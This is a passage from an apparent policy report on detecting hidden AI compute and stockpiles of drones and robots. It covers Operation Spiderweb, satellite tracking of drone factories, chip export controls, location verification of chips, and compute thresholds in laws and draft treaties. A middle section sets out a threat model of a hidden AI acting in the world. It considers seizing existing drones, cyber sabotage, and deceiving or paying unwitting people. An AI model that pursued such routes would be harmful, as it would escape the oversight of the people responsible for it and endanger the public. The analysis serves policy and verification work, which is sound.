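| Minimum useful scale | 10,000 H100s to train a GPT-4-scale model, far fewer to run one | About 100 for a surprise raid, thousands a month for a war | Hundreds for a large raid | Probably thousands; no military record |
| Cost at that scale | $340 million | Under $150,000 for the raid | About $10 million for 200 | About $31 million per thousand |
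| Supply bottleneck | Chips, nearly all from one manufacturer | Components | Foreign parts and machine tools | Hands and reliable suppliers |
| Power use | Constant and heavy | None in storage | None in storage | Light, and only when working |
| Testing | Indoors | Outdoor flights | Long outdoor flights | Mostly indoors |
| Staff | Dozens to a few hundred | A pilot for each drone in the air | Up to 20,000 at one factory | Technicians and supervisors |
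| Time to build | 18 to 30 months | Days to weeks from existing makers | About a year for a factory | Months to convert a factory, longer to make the robots reliable |
| Civilian appearance | Same as a commercial data centre | Ordinary until armed | Military | Ordinary |

Stored drones and robots would take up more space than the chips. At the density that Koopmanschap and Barten assume, 151,000 H100e would fit into about 30,000 square metres. At one square metre each, 83,000 humanoids would need 83,000 square metres. Seven million boxed FPV drones, at about 0.03 cubic metres each and stacked three metres high, would cover 70,000 square metres, not counting aisles. A Shahed is about 3.5 metres long and 2.5 metres across, so 67,000 assembled ones side by side would cover nearly 600,000 square metres. But an owner could divide any of these stocks among many ordinary warehouses, and warehouses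 holding smaller drones would stand out less.

Stored machines are easier to hide than chips in one respect, because chips are useful only while they are drawing power. Eagle Mountain probably draws about 160 MW in all. The humanoids might draw 17 to 42 MW if they all worked at once, assuming 200 to 500 watts each, and almost nothing when switched off. Thermal cameras and electricity records are therefore much less useful for finding a stockpile of machines than for finding a data centre.

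Factories are easier to find than warehouses. CSIS used satellite images to follow the Russian drone factory at Yelabuga as it grew from two unfinished buildings in late 2021 to as many as 116 buildings over 2.8 square kilometres, with housing for about 20,000 workers. The images showed a security wall, anti-drone netting over the roofs, and an earth-covered bunker of the kind that usually stores explosives. *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed-136 Drone Factory*, by Albright, Burkhard and Cheng, describes an image from late November in which snow covers every visible building except the two that make the drones. Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* reports that this expansion took place between May 2025 and May 2026.

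But CSIS says these images cannot confirm production rates, so outside estimates of Russian output are imprecise. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show* gives a figure of 5,500 a month for Yelabuga and also reports a claim by Ukrainian intelligence that Russia planned to make up to 11,000 attack drones of various models in August. The two figures measure different things, and neither comes from counting drones. Russia could put some of its production into storage every month without any change visible to satellites.

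Small drones don't need a large factory like the one at Yelabuga. Ukraine alone has more than 160 makers, many of which must be fairly small, and no single manufacturer controls the supply the way TSMC controls the supply of AI chips. Parts can still run short. Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that American makers fell behind for lack of parts. In Ukraine, a sharp worldwide rise in the price of optical fibre forced the government to adjust its contracts for drones that trail a fibre cable, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). A large secret order might therefore move prices, but a price rise would be weak evidence of one because most of these parts also have civilian buyers.

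A hidden stockpile of today's humanoid robots would be of very little use, because humanoids are limited more by what they can do than by how many companies can make. The robots in Tesla's factories work in supervised areas on tasks that engineers have programmed individually, and their hands break. Tesla now does not expect to deliver any to customers until late 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, data collection and research accounted for over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, compared with 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses.

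### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled into Russia and hidden in wooden cabins on lorries. Some of the damaged aircraft were thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* says that the SBU spent over 18 months planning the attack, smuggled in about 150 drones and launched 117. At $600 to $1,000 each, the 150 drones cost $90,000 to $150,000, about as much as three to five H100e at Eagle Mountain. This excludes the cost of the lorries, explosives and staff time.

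The SBU says it hit 41 aircraft. The Washington Post found damage to at least 12 in satellite images (Stars and Stripes, 2025), though clouds hid some of the bases and Russia may have removed wreckage. Even 12 would be a large number for such a small force to hit.

Most of what is known about the preparations comes from the SBU and its chief, Vasyl Maliuk, who had reasons to make the operation sound impressive. He said the drone builders did not know what the drones were for, and the cabin builders did not know the cabins would hold drones. The operation still came close to failure. Customs officers held up some of the equipment because Russia had banned its import, and Maliuk said the SBU bribed them. UNITED24 Media reports that an associate once opened a cabin's roof by accident and a driver saw the drones. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* reports that the attack on a fifth base failed because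 munitions exploded on the way there.

So there were clues at the border, on the road and in a rented building, but nobody put them together in time. Russian security forces raided a warehouse in Chelyabinsk on the evening of the attack and found it empty, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian warehouse reportedly storing Ukrainian drones raided by security forces* (2025). They evidently traced the building within hours once they had a reason to look for it.

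Spiderweb shows that a state can secretly prepare a small drone force, even inside a hostile country. It is much weaker evidence about large forces, partly because Ukraine did not have to hide its drone production. Ukraine was at war and openly made about 3 million FPV drones in 2025. Spiderweb's 150 drones were equal to one in 20,000 of those. The SBU hid where a few drones went, which is closer to diverting a few chips from a huge lawful supply than to building a secret factory.

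Risk also grows with the number of journeys. Suppose that each lorry carries 30 drones and has an independent 2% chance of exposing the whole operation. With five lorries, the chance of exposure is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10%,

but with 100 lorries, carrying 3,000 drones, it is 87%. The 2% is a guess, and it may be too low for Spiderweb, in which one load exploded and a driver saw inside another. A state storing drones on its own territory would have a much lower risk per lorry, since its own police and customs officers would be on its side. It could probably build up a large secret stock of small drones over several years if it already had a big drone industry.

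A large robot force would be harder to hide. Each of Spiderweb's drones had to work once, for a few minutes, with a person flying it. Robots meant to hold territory or run factories would need years of repairs, spare parts, charging and practice, all of which would involve more people and suppliers. The force would also have to use machines that no army has yet shown to work on that scale.

### Verifying limits on autonomous weapons

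Arms-control talks on autonomous weapons don't offer a way to watch for hidden machines, because they concern how a weapon makes decisions, not how many a state owns. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that a group of government experts should spend 2027 and 2028 drafting international rules, but left open whether the rules would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and that the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within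 two years* (2026), and some observers now suggest negotiating outside the convention so that a few states can't block the outcome.

UN guidance defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. An inspector would find it very hard to check whether a drone meets this definition, because new software can make a piloted drone autonomous. CSIS thinks AI may have helped the pilots aim in the Spiderweb attack, but found no public confirmation that any drone struck on its own. If analysts can't settle this with published video of an attack, an inspector looking at stored drones has little chance of doing so.

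Nuclear arms control dealt with a similar problem more successfully. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation. The paper argues that such treaties depend on physical measurements that trained experts can check, and that nothing equivalent exists for AI systems.

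This makes a limit on numbers easier to verify than a limit on autonomy. Inspectors could count large drones, launchers and factories, much as they once counted missiles. Small drones are too numerous and too easy to make to count reliably. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that no outside authority can force a state to keep an arms-control agreement, so each side relies on the threat that others will build the weapon too. That threat works only if the others can detect a violation.

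As with drones and robots, knowing what computing hardware exists is different from knowing what it does, but limits on compute are more developed. A compute threshold is a number, and a chip's speed is a physical property that inspectors can test. Anyone who wanted to limit autonomous weapons might therefore have more success monitoring the computers that train the weapons' software than examining the weapons. This applies at least to software that takes a lot of compute to train, which probably excludes a program that flies a small drone into a vehicle.

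### Whether compute is easier to hide

The owner of computing power can rent it out, switch it from one task to another and present it as ordinary business, which some people cite as reasons it is easier to hide than machines. Humanoid robots have some of the same advantages. Counterpoint Research describes a rental market for them in China, mostly for entertainment, and a company could own thousands without arousing suspicion. They can't yet switch tasks easily, but with better software, a fleet of warehouse robots could be put to a different use overnight, and satellite images wouldn't show the change.

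Some drones are easier to hide than others. An unarmed quadcopter is an ordinary product, but nobody rents out armed ones. Larger attack drones have no civilian use that could disguise their purpose, and their factories need places to store explosives.

The argument is less convincing about whether the chips exist, because inspectors could count them at the factory, and a rented chip still has an owner and an address. Inspectors could not count small drones in a comparable way. If two states agreed to declare everything they had, 100,000 undeclared H100e would account for a far larger share of the other side's uncertainty about chips than 100,000 undeclared FPV drones would of its uncertainty about drones. The chips would cost $3.4 billion and the drones $35 million.

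Larger sites are also harder to hide. A site as large as Eagle Mountain is visible from space, and Epoch AI could tell from images of its cooling fans that two of its buildings were running. A cluster below about 10 MW might escape notice, as might a workshop that assembles drones. Inside a known building, it is easier to conceal what computers are doing than what any armed machine is doing. But a stock of small drones is easier to keep secret from everyone than a stock of chips, because the drones need neither power nor a rare component.

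### Whether hidden compute needs visible factories

The history of the Yelabuga drone plant supports the Plan A critic's expectation that rivals would notice a secret project's robot and drone factories. The plant had large buildings already under construction, a foreign drone design and help from at least one other government, but regular production still didn't begin until September 2023, about 13 months after construction resumed in August 2022. Satellites could photograph the site throughout that time. Even if an AI designed a better drone, someone would still have to manufacture it in quantity.

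However, the factories need not be new. Tesla stopped making two of its car models at its plant in Fremont, California, in early May 2026, and by August it was building several hundred robots a week there. Tesla announced the change, but the building would have looked much the same from above. A country with large car and electronics industries could make a similar switch in a few months, which is too little time for observers who rely on spotting new construction. Suppliers and workers would notice the switch sooner.

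A hidden AI could also use machines that already exist. Ukraine plans to build 7 million drones this year and the United States wants more than 200,000 AI-enabled ones by 2027. If software could replace the pilots, a state with a large declared stock of drones could become much stronger without building more. Its rivals would know how many drones it had but would underestimate what they could do.

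Cyber operations can cause physical damage without the attacker having to manufacture weapons. The Stuxnet worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by around 2010, using the plant's own equipment. It delayed the programme but did not end it, because Iran replaced the machines. Such an attack can weaken a rival or gain time, but it can't occupy a city, and the victim usually repairs the damage and fixes the vulnerability that let the attacker in.

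An AI that can persuade or pay people could also act in the world without robots. The Russian drivers who took the Spiderweb cabins to the air bases did not know what they were carrying, according to CSIS. Yelabuga recruits young women from abroad by promising them education and then puts them to work in the plant, The New Voice of Ukraine reports. States backed both schemes, and people who discover they were deceived may talk. But neither deception required advanced technology, and a capable AI could presumably attempt many at once.

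How soon the owner of hidden compute needs visible production therefore depends on the owner's goal. Sabotage, theft or a single raid may need no factory at all, as the cost of the Spiderweb drones suggests. Replacing an army or a workforce would take millions of machines, and making them would require so much material, labour and electricity that outsiders could hardly miss it. Seizing machines that other people have already built is an intermediate case. It would involve no construction to detect, so the security measures of the machines' owners would matter more than satellites.

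## What export controls can and cannot prevent

Export controls apply when a chip, or a machine for making chips, passes from one owner or country to another. If the destination or buyer is on a restricted list, the seller needs a government licence to ship. American controls matter most because American companies design most AI chips and nearly all the factories that make them use American technology.

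### Chips, equipment and buyers

BIS decides whether a chip needs a licence mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), a measure it also uses for remote access. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a little under a third of the H100's, needs a licence for China. Slower chips can also need one if their performance is high for their area, because a buyer could otherwise combine several of them into a fast processor.

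The controls also apply to chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan falls under US law if its makers used certain American technology or software. For other goods, BIS usually exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster notes that sellers can't rely on that exemption when they know the chips will go to a data centre covered by the November 2026 rule on remote access.

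Controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to limit how many chips China can make. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its EUV machines there. In October 2022 BIS restricted sales of other advanced equipment and required Americans to get a licence before helping China's most advanced chip factories. In December 2024 it extended the controls to more equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*.

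Some restrictions depend on the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations, including Huawei, that need a licence even for many ordinary goods. A company with a Chinese parent also needs a licence for advanced chips, wherever it operates.

### Changes since 2022

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts fast chips with fast links, and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | BIS drops the test of link speed, which Nvidia had met by slowing the links on its chips for China |
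| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more equipment |
| January 2025 | BIS issues worldwide licensing rules for chips, and stricter checks for chip factories |
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the worldwide rules |
| July 2025 | The government agrees to license the H20 |
| January 2026 | BIS begins considering licences for the faster H200 case by case |
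| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and adds licence requirements for five countries |

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the October 2023 limits. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

296 × 8 = 2,368,

just under 2,400, where a lower tier of controls began. That is only 15% of the H100's figure. But the H20's memory supplies data about a fifth faster than the H100's, and running a finished model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. The H20 was therefore a poor chip for training and quite a good one for inference.

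In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that its H20 chip needed an export licence because of its memory and link speeds, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Three months later the government reversed the decision. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China, but by then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

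BIS went further in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It had presumed that it would refuse licences for chips like the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, but now considers them case by case. The seller must show that exports won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. If those customers had received a million H200s, for example, 500,000 could lawfully go to China. That is 500,000 H100e, not far below the median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

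*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these licences were still available in early December. The newer Blackwell chips remain banned. The AI Overwatch Act would put that ban into law for at least 18 months, so BIS could not lift it by changing its policy. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the House has included the act in the final version of the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, to restrict sales of both chips and chipmaking equipment. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure. As of 9 December, Congress was expected to pass the new bill within days.

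The November 2026 rule also requires exporters to get a licence to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the final user or its parent is headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster. Most countries in Southeast Asia had previously been able to import chips freely, which made front companies there very useful to smugglers. Megaspeed, as a Singaporean company, would not qualify for the exemption.

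The same rule formally cancelled most of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the worldwide system of controls issued in January 2025. That system covered chips and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced unpublished AI models. The United States has therefore dropped its control on models, while China is proposing one.

### China's proposal

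On 16 October 2026, China published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), 23 of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November.

The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents built for defence or critical infrastructure (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). It could restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more, along with some chip-design technologies. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry said the changes did not target any country and would help keep AI "under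 human control".

China's proposed AI export controls would do little to stop anyone from collecting chips, but they could affect Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not giving foreigners access through a programming interface. A company that wanted to run a restricted model in a Malaysian data centre might need China's permission to send it there, and the data centre might need an American licence for its chips, in which case both governments would have a record of the arrangement.

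### From licence to prosecution

An exporter applying for a license tells BIS the product, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. BIS usually passes the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to object. Officials can refuse the license or attach conditions, such as a limit on quantity. This is the only stage at which the government can stop a shipment without finding it first, but officials rely on what the applicant tells them about the buyer.

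Sellers must check buyers against the government's lists and look for warning signs, such as an order far too large for the customer's business. Ignoring these signs doesn't protect a seller from liability, because the law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. Chip factories have a similar duty. After it emerged in 2024 that TSMC had unknowingly made circuits that ended up in Huawei's AI chips, BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which requires factories to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they have good evidence otherwise. The November 2026 rule narrowed the kinds of evidence that factories may use when BIS has not approved the chip's designer.

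BIS can also visit a buyer before or after a shipment. It carries out somewhat more than a thousand of these end-use checks in a typical year, across all controlled products. Each visit requires the host country's cooperation, and in China commerce ministry officials arrange the visit and attend it. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on a warning list, and after another 60 days on the Entity List. The threat of being listed puts some pressure on companies that want to keep importing, but not on a buyer that hid its identity.

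American customs officers see an electronic declaration for each controlled shipment and can hold the shipment for inspection. They can't inspect goods that are later re-exported from another country, such as from Malaysia to Hong Kong, so they need help from countries whose own laws may not forbid the trade.

Prosecutors can seek up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each deliberate violation. BIS can instead impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction without proving intent, but it often settles for less. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over about $1.1 billion of unlicensed drive sales to Huawei that had ended in 2021.

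BIS does all this with fewer than 600 people, who also handle other exports, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Congress gave it $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and $235 million for 2026. Company-1 in the Super Micro case allegedly bought hardware worth more than ten times the 2026 budget in two years. The November rule has added to the agency's work by requiring licences for five more countries. BIS, which has to enforce the rule, says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

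### Checking where a chip is

Location verification, which confirms by technical means that a chip is where its owner says it is, could make up for some of this shortage of inspectors. One method measures how long a signal takes to travel to the chip and back. A trusted reference server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server checks the signature and the round-trip time. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the signed reply in advance.

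Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

(200,000 km/s × 0.010 s) ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

The time is divided by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. Indirect cables, busy network equipment or the signing may take up most of that time, in which case the chip is much closer than the calculated distance. Each millisecond of such delay adds 100 km to the apparent distance.

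| Place | Approximate distance from Singapore | Shortest possible round trip by fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 320 km | 3 ms |
| Jakarta | 900 km | 9 ms |
| Hong Kong | 2,600 km | 26 ms |
| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 38 ms |

If a chip replies to a reference server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in Hong Kong or Shanghai. It could be in Malaysia or Indonesia, and only a server closer to the chip could determine which country it is in. A cautious inspector would also allow for radio or laser links, which carry signals at nearly 300,000 km per second and extend the maximum possible distance to 1,500 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is still too far away, at almost 2,000 km from Singapore.

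A server in Taipei would be less useful, because Shanghai and Hong Kong are both within 1,000 km of it. The chip's reply would have to arrive within about 2 milliseconds to show that the chip was in Taiwan rather than on the Chinese coast across the strait.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be in Shanghai, or in Kuala Lumpur on a bad connection. A chip that doesn't respond might be broken, in storage or in a Chinese data centre without an internet link. Investigators would still have to find out which, but they would know which serial numbers to ask about. The dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case could not have signed a reply.

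The method works only if the chip's key stays secret, since any device with a copy could answer in its place. It also shows where the chip is only at the time of the check, and doesn't show who is using it or what it is running. A chip in Malaysia would pass the test even if a company in Beijing rented all of its time.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

As introduced in May 2025, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required the Commerce Department to mandate location verification on exported advanced chips within 180 days. A House committee later approved an amended version 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). A less specific June 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) allows a year and calls for a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

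That mechanism could be an inspection of the facility, a statement from the company or a signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. A law that accepted company statements would add little protection against smugglers willing to lie, whereas a signal signed by the chip would be much harder to fake.

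FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group in Washington, supports the bill, arguing that the United States is in an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

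Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, could help. It lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia made the software compulsory for specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States at the end of November 2026. Nvidia also appointed a compliance chief who will report to Jensen Huang and the board.

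This should help with customers like Megaspeed. It will help less with chips that pass through a server maker to a buyer Nvidia has never dealt with, because that buyer has no reason to install the software. Nvidia also earns money from the customers it monitors, so regulators would have more reason to trust the results if they could see the data themselves.

China has treated chip tracking as a security threat. In July 2025, two weeks after the US government agreed to license exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back doors that could let an outsider locate the chip or shut it down. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features but published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and that adding them would give hackers a weakness to exploit.

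A chip can answer a location check without giving anyone control of it, so Nvidia can consistently offer location checks and reject outside control of its chips. But a customer can't easily confirm that a secret key and firmware do only what the manufacturer says. Publishing the code and letting outsiders test it would help reassure ordinary buyers, but the Chinese government might still prefer its own companies to use Huawei's chips.

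### How much the controls have slowed China

The best evidence that the controls have an effect is that Chinese buyers pay smugglers up to twice the manufacturer's price, which they would not do if they could get enough computing power lawfully. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, also said in 2024 that the chip bans were a bigger problem for his company than money, and the company had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective.

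China also has much smaller sites than the United States and far less computing power in total. Some of that gap might exist even without export controls, because American technology companies have spent far more on data centres, but the high black-market prices suggest that shortages explain a good part of it.

Much of the computing power that Chinese companies use has come through gaps in the controls. ChinaTalk estimates that chips abroad and smuggled chips make up a little over half of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents available to these companies. The rest are Chinese-made chips and legally imported chips, which were either bought before the controls tightened or slow enough to be allowed.

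The November rule will test what happens when one of the larger gaps closes. Suppose that Chinese companies lost the whole million H100e they use abroad, leaving 1.8 million. If that stock could grow 3.3-fold a year, as the world's does, it would return to 2.8 million after

ln(2.8 ÷ 1.8) ÷ ln(3.3) ≈ 0.37 years,

or four to five months. If it only doubled each year, the recovery would take nearly eight months. This is a crude estimate, and the controls themselves make fast growth inside China less likely. Chinese companies would also still be further behind foreign competitors, whose own stocks would have grown in the meantime.

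In an early sign of disruption, customers or providers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm of that name. The firm expects that Chinese laboratories may do more of their training at home and keep running finished models abroad. Critics can cite the lost business as the cost of the rule, and supporters can cite it as a measure of how much computing power was previously available to Chinese customers.

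The same summary cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 14 MW per 10,000 H100s, that would equal about 1.1 million H100s, which is well above Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling but within its range. SemiAnalysis's figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

Critics can also point to the size of recent Chinese models. Chan reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters. Parameter counts alone don't show how much computing power went into the models, because many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each word. It also isn't public how much of the work ran on smuggled or rented chips. If most of it did, stricter enforcement could slow the next models, but it will achieve less if Chinese developers have instead learned to do more with fewer chips.

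The cost to American companies is easier to see. Huang has said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips fell from about 95% to nothing, and he argues that this gives Chinese rivals customers and revenue they would otherwise lack. Chinese regulators caused part of that loss by discouraging purchases of chips that Washington was willing to license. China has still objected to losing access to American chips. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that it objected in July to the three bills now in the defence package.

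Licensed sales give investigators a place to start, because the buyer of an H200 under the January rule has given its name and must check who uses the chip remotely. A ban leaves China with fewer chips, but a larger share of them arrive without accurate records. A ban is probably better for limiting China's total computing power, but licensing some sales helps investigators learn where that power is, provided that BIS checks what buyers say.

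### Chips made in China

Huawei is the main alternative to Nvidia in China. Even the highest outside estimate of its 2025 production, about 530,000 H100e, is only slightly above the 480,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China that year. So domestic production may have become significant, but it could not yet replace Nvidia's chips.

The controls on equipment explain much of the difference. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to print the finest circuits in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. They also have trouble getting enough high-bandwidth memory. Huawei has relied partly on stocks its suppliers built up before the December 2024 rule, and on the circuits TSMC unknowingly made for it.

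This matters for Huang's argument because, if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, blocking Nvidia doesn't increase Huawei's output in the short run. Factories and memory limit that output. Over several years, the extra revenue could pay for better factories, and programmers who now use Nvidia's software would have a reason to learn Huawei's. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment slow that process, but they also give the Chinese government a stronger reason to fund Chinese-made equipment. Nobody has good evidence on how quickly that equipment will become competitive.

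Once a Chinese factory can make a chip with Chinese equipment, it no longer needs anything that BIS licenses. BIS has also tried to restrict the use of some Chinese chips that still depend on American technology. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere could violate US law, because Huawei had probably used such technology to make them. The warning may deter a data centre in Malaysia, but a state-owned one in China has little reason to heed it.

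### Chips that never cross a border

A government can hide chips it already owns by moving them from a known data centre to a secret one on its own territory, which requires no licence, supplier or customs declaration. China would need only 10,000 of its roughly 1.8 million domestic H100e, about 0.6%, to train a model on GPT-4's scale. Location verification might reveal such a move, but most existing chips lack the feature, and the government would have to let them reply.

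The controls are also one-sided. They give China no information about secret American data centres, and they would not reveal a training run that an American company hid from its own government, since the company would not need to export anything. A treaty partner would have to rely on inspections and record-sharing that both sides had agreed to.

Export controls mainly limit how fast a state's hidden project can grow. A country that could not import or make more chips would fall behind as the world's stock grew, and it would have to replace failed chips with chips from other work. In the meantime, the hidden cluster could do as much computation as before.

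## Monitoring declared computing power under laws and agreements

Under an agreement to limit AI development, inspectors would have to check what each country's declared data centres were doing and make sure that it had no large undeclared ones. Even a perfect check of the declared sites would not rule out others. Suppose a country declares 1.8 million H100e and inspectors correctly account for every operation those chips perform. Their records would be the same whether or not the country also had 10,000 H100s in a disguised warehouse.

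*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, divides verification into four checks. Inspectors would have to confirm that operators did the work they declared, that the rules allowed this work, that the known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that nobody was hiding data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A cheat has to defeat only one check, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest one. If inspectors would catch only 20% of hidden sites, raising the detection rate at declared sites from 99% to 99.9% would make no difference.

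A government might also do half of a forbidden training run at a declared site and half at a hidden one. To counter this, the paper proposes a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

### What current laws require

Existing AI safety laws rely mostly on what developers report about themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law will require similar frameworks, give developers 72 hours to report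 an incident, and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as a first for a state law. An auditor can find out whether a company follows its own framework, but the audit is unlikely to uncover a developer that never came forward, because it starts with a company the state already knows about.

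The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, and gives officials more power. The European Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate its model. But the Act exempts AI systems for military and national security purposes, which would worry a rival government most.

None of these laws requires a developer to list its chips or accept meters in its data centres. That may not matter much within one country, where a government that suspects a false report can search the company's offices and question its cloud provider, which has little reason to lie for a customer. Under an agreement between the United States and China, though, either government might be hiding a project, and it could tell its cloud companies, chip makers and utilities to support a false account. Verification would have to work even if everyone on the other side took part in the deception.

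Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This would give American officials practice at monitoring AI companies, but China would have no reason to accept their findings without verifying them.

### Four compute thresholds

The most detailed draft of an international agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between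 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developer reports on itself | 289 days |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developer notifies the Commission and manages risks | 29 days |
| Scher agreement, upper limit | 10^24 FLOP | Training is illegal | 3 days |
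| Scher agreement, lower limit | 10^22 FLOP | Training needs inspectors' approval | 42 minutes |

(The times assume 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers.)

Some models that anyone can already download took more computation to train than the upper limit in the Scher agreement allows. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Covenant-72B, the largest model trained over the internet, took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and would have needed approval. Nobody can recall published models, so the draft limits further training of them to 10^23 FLOP.

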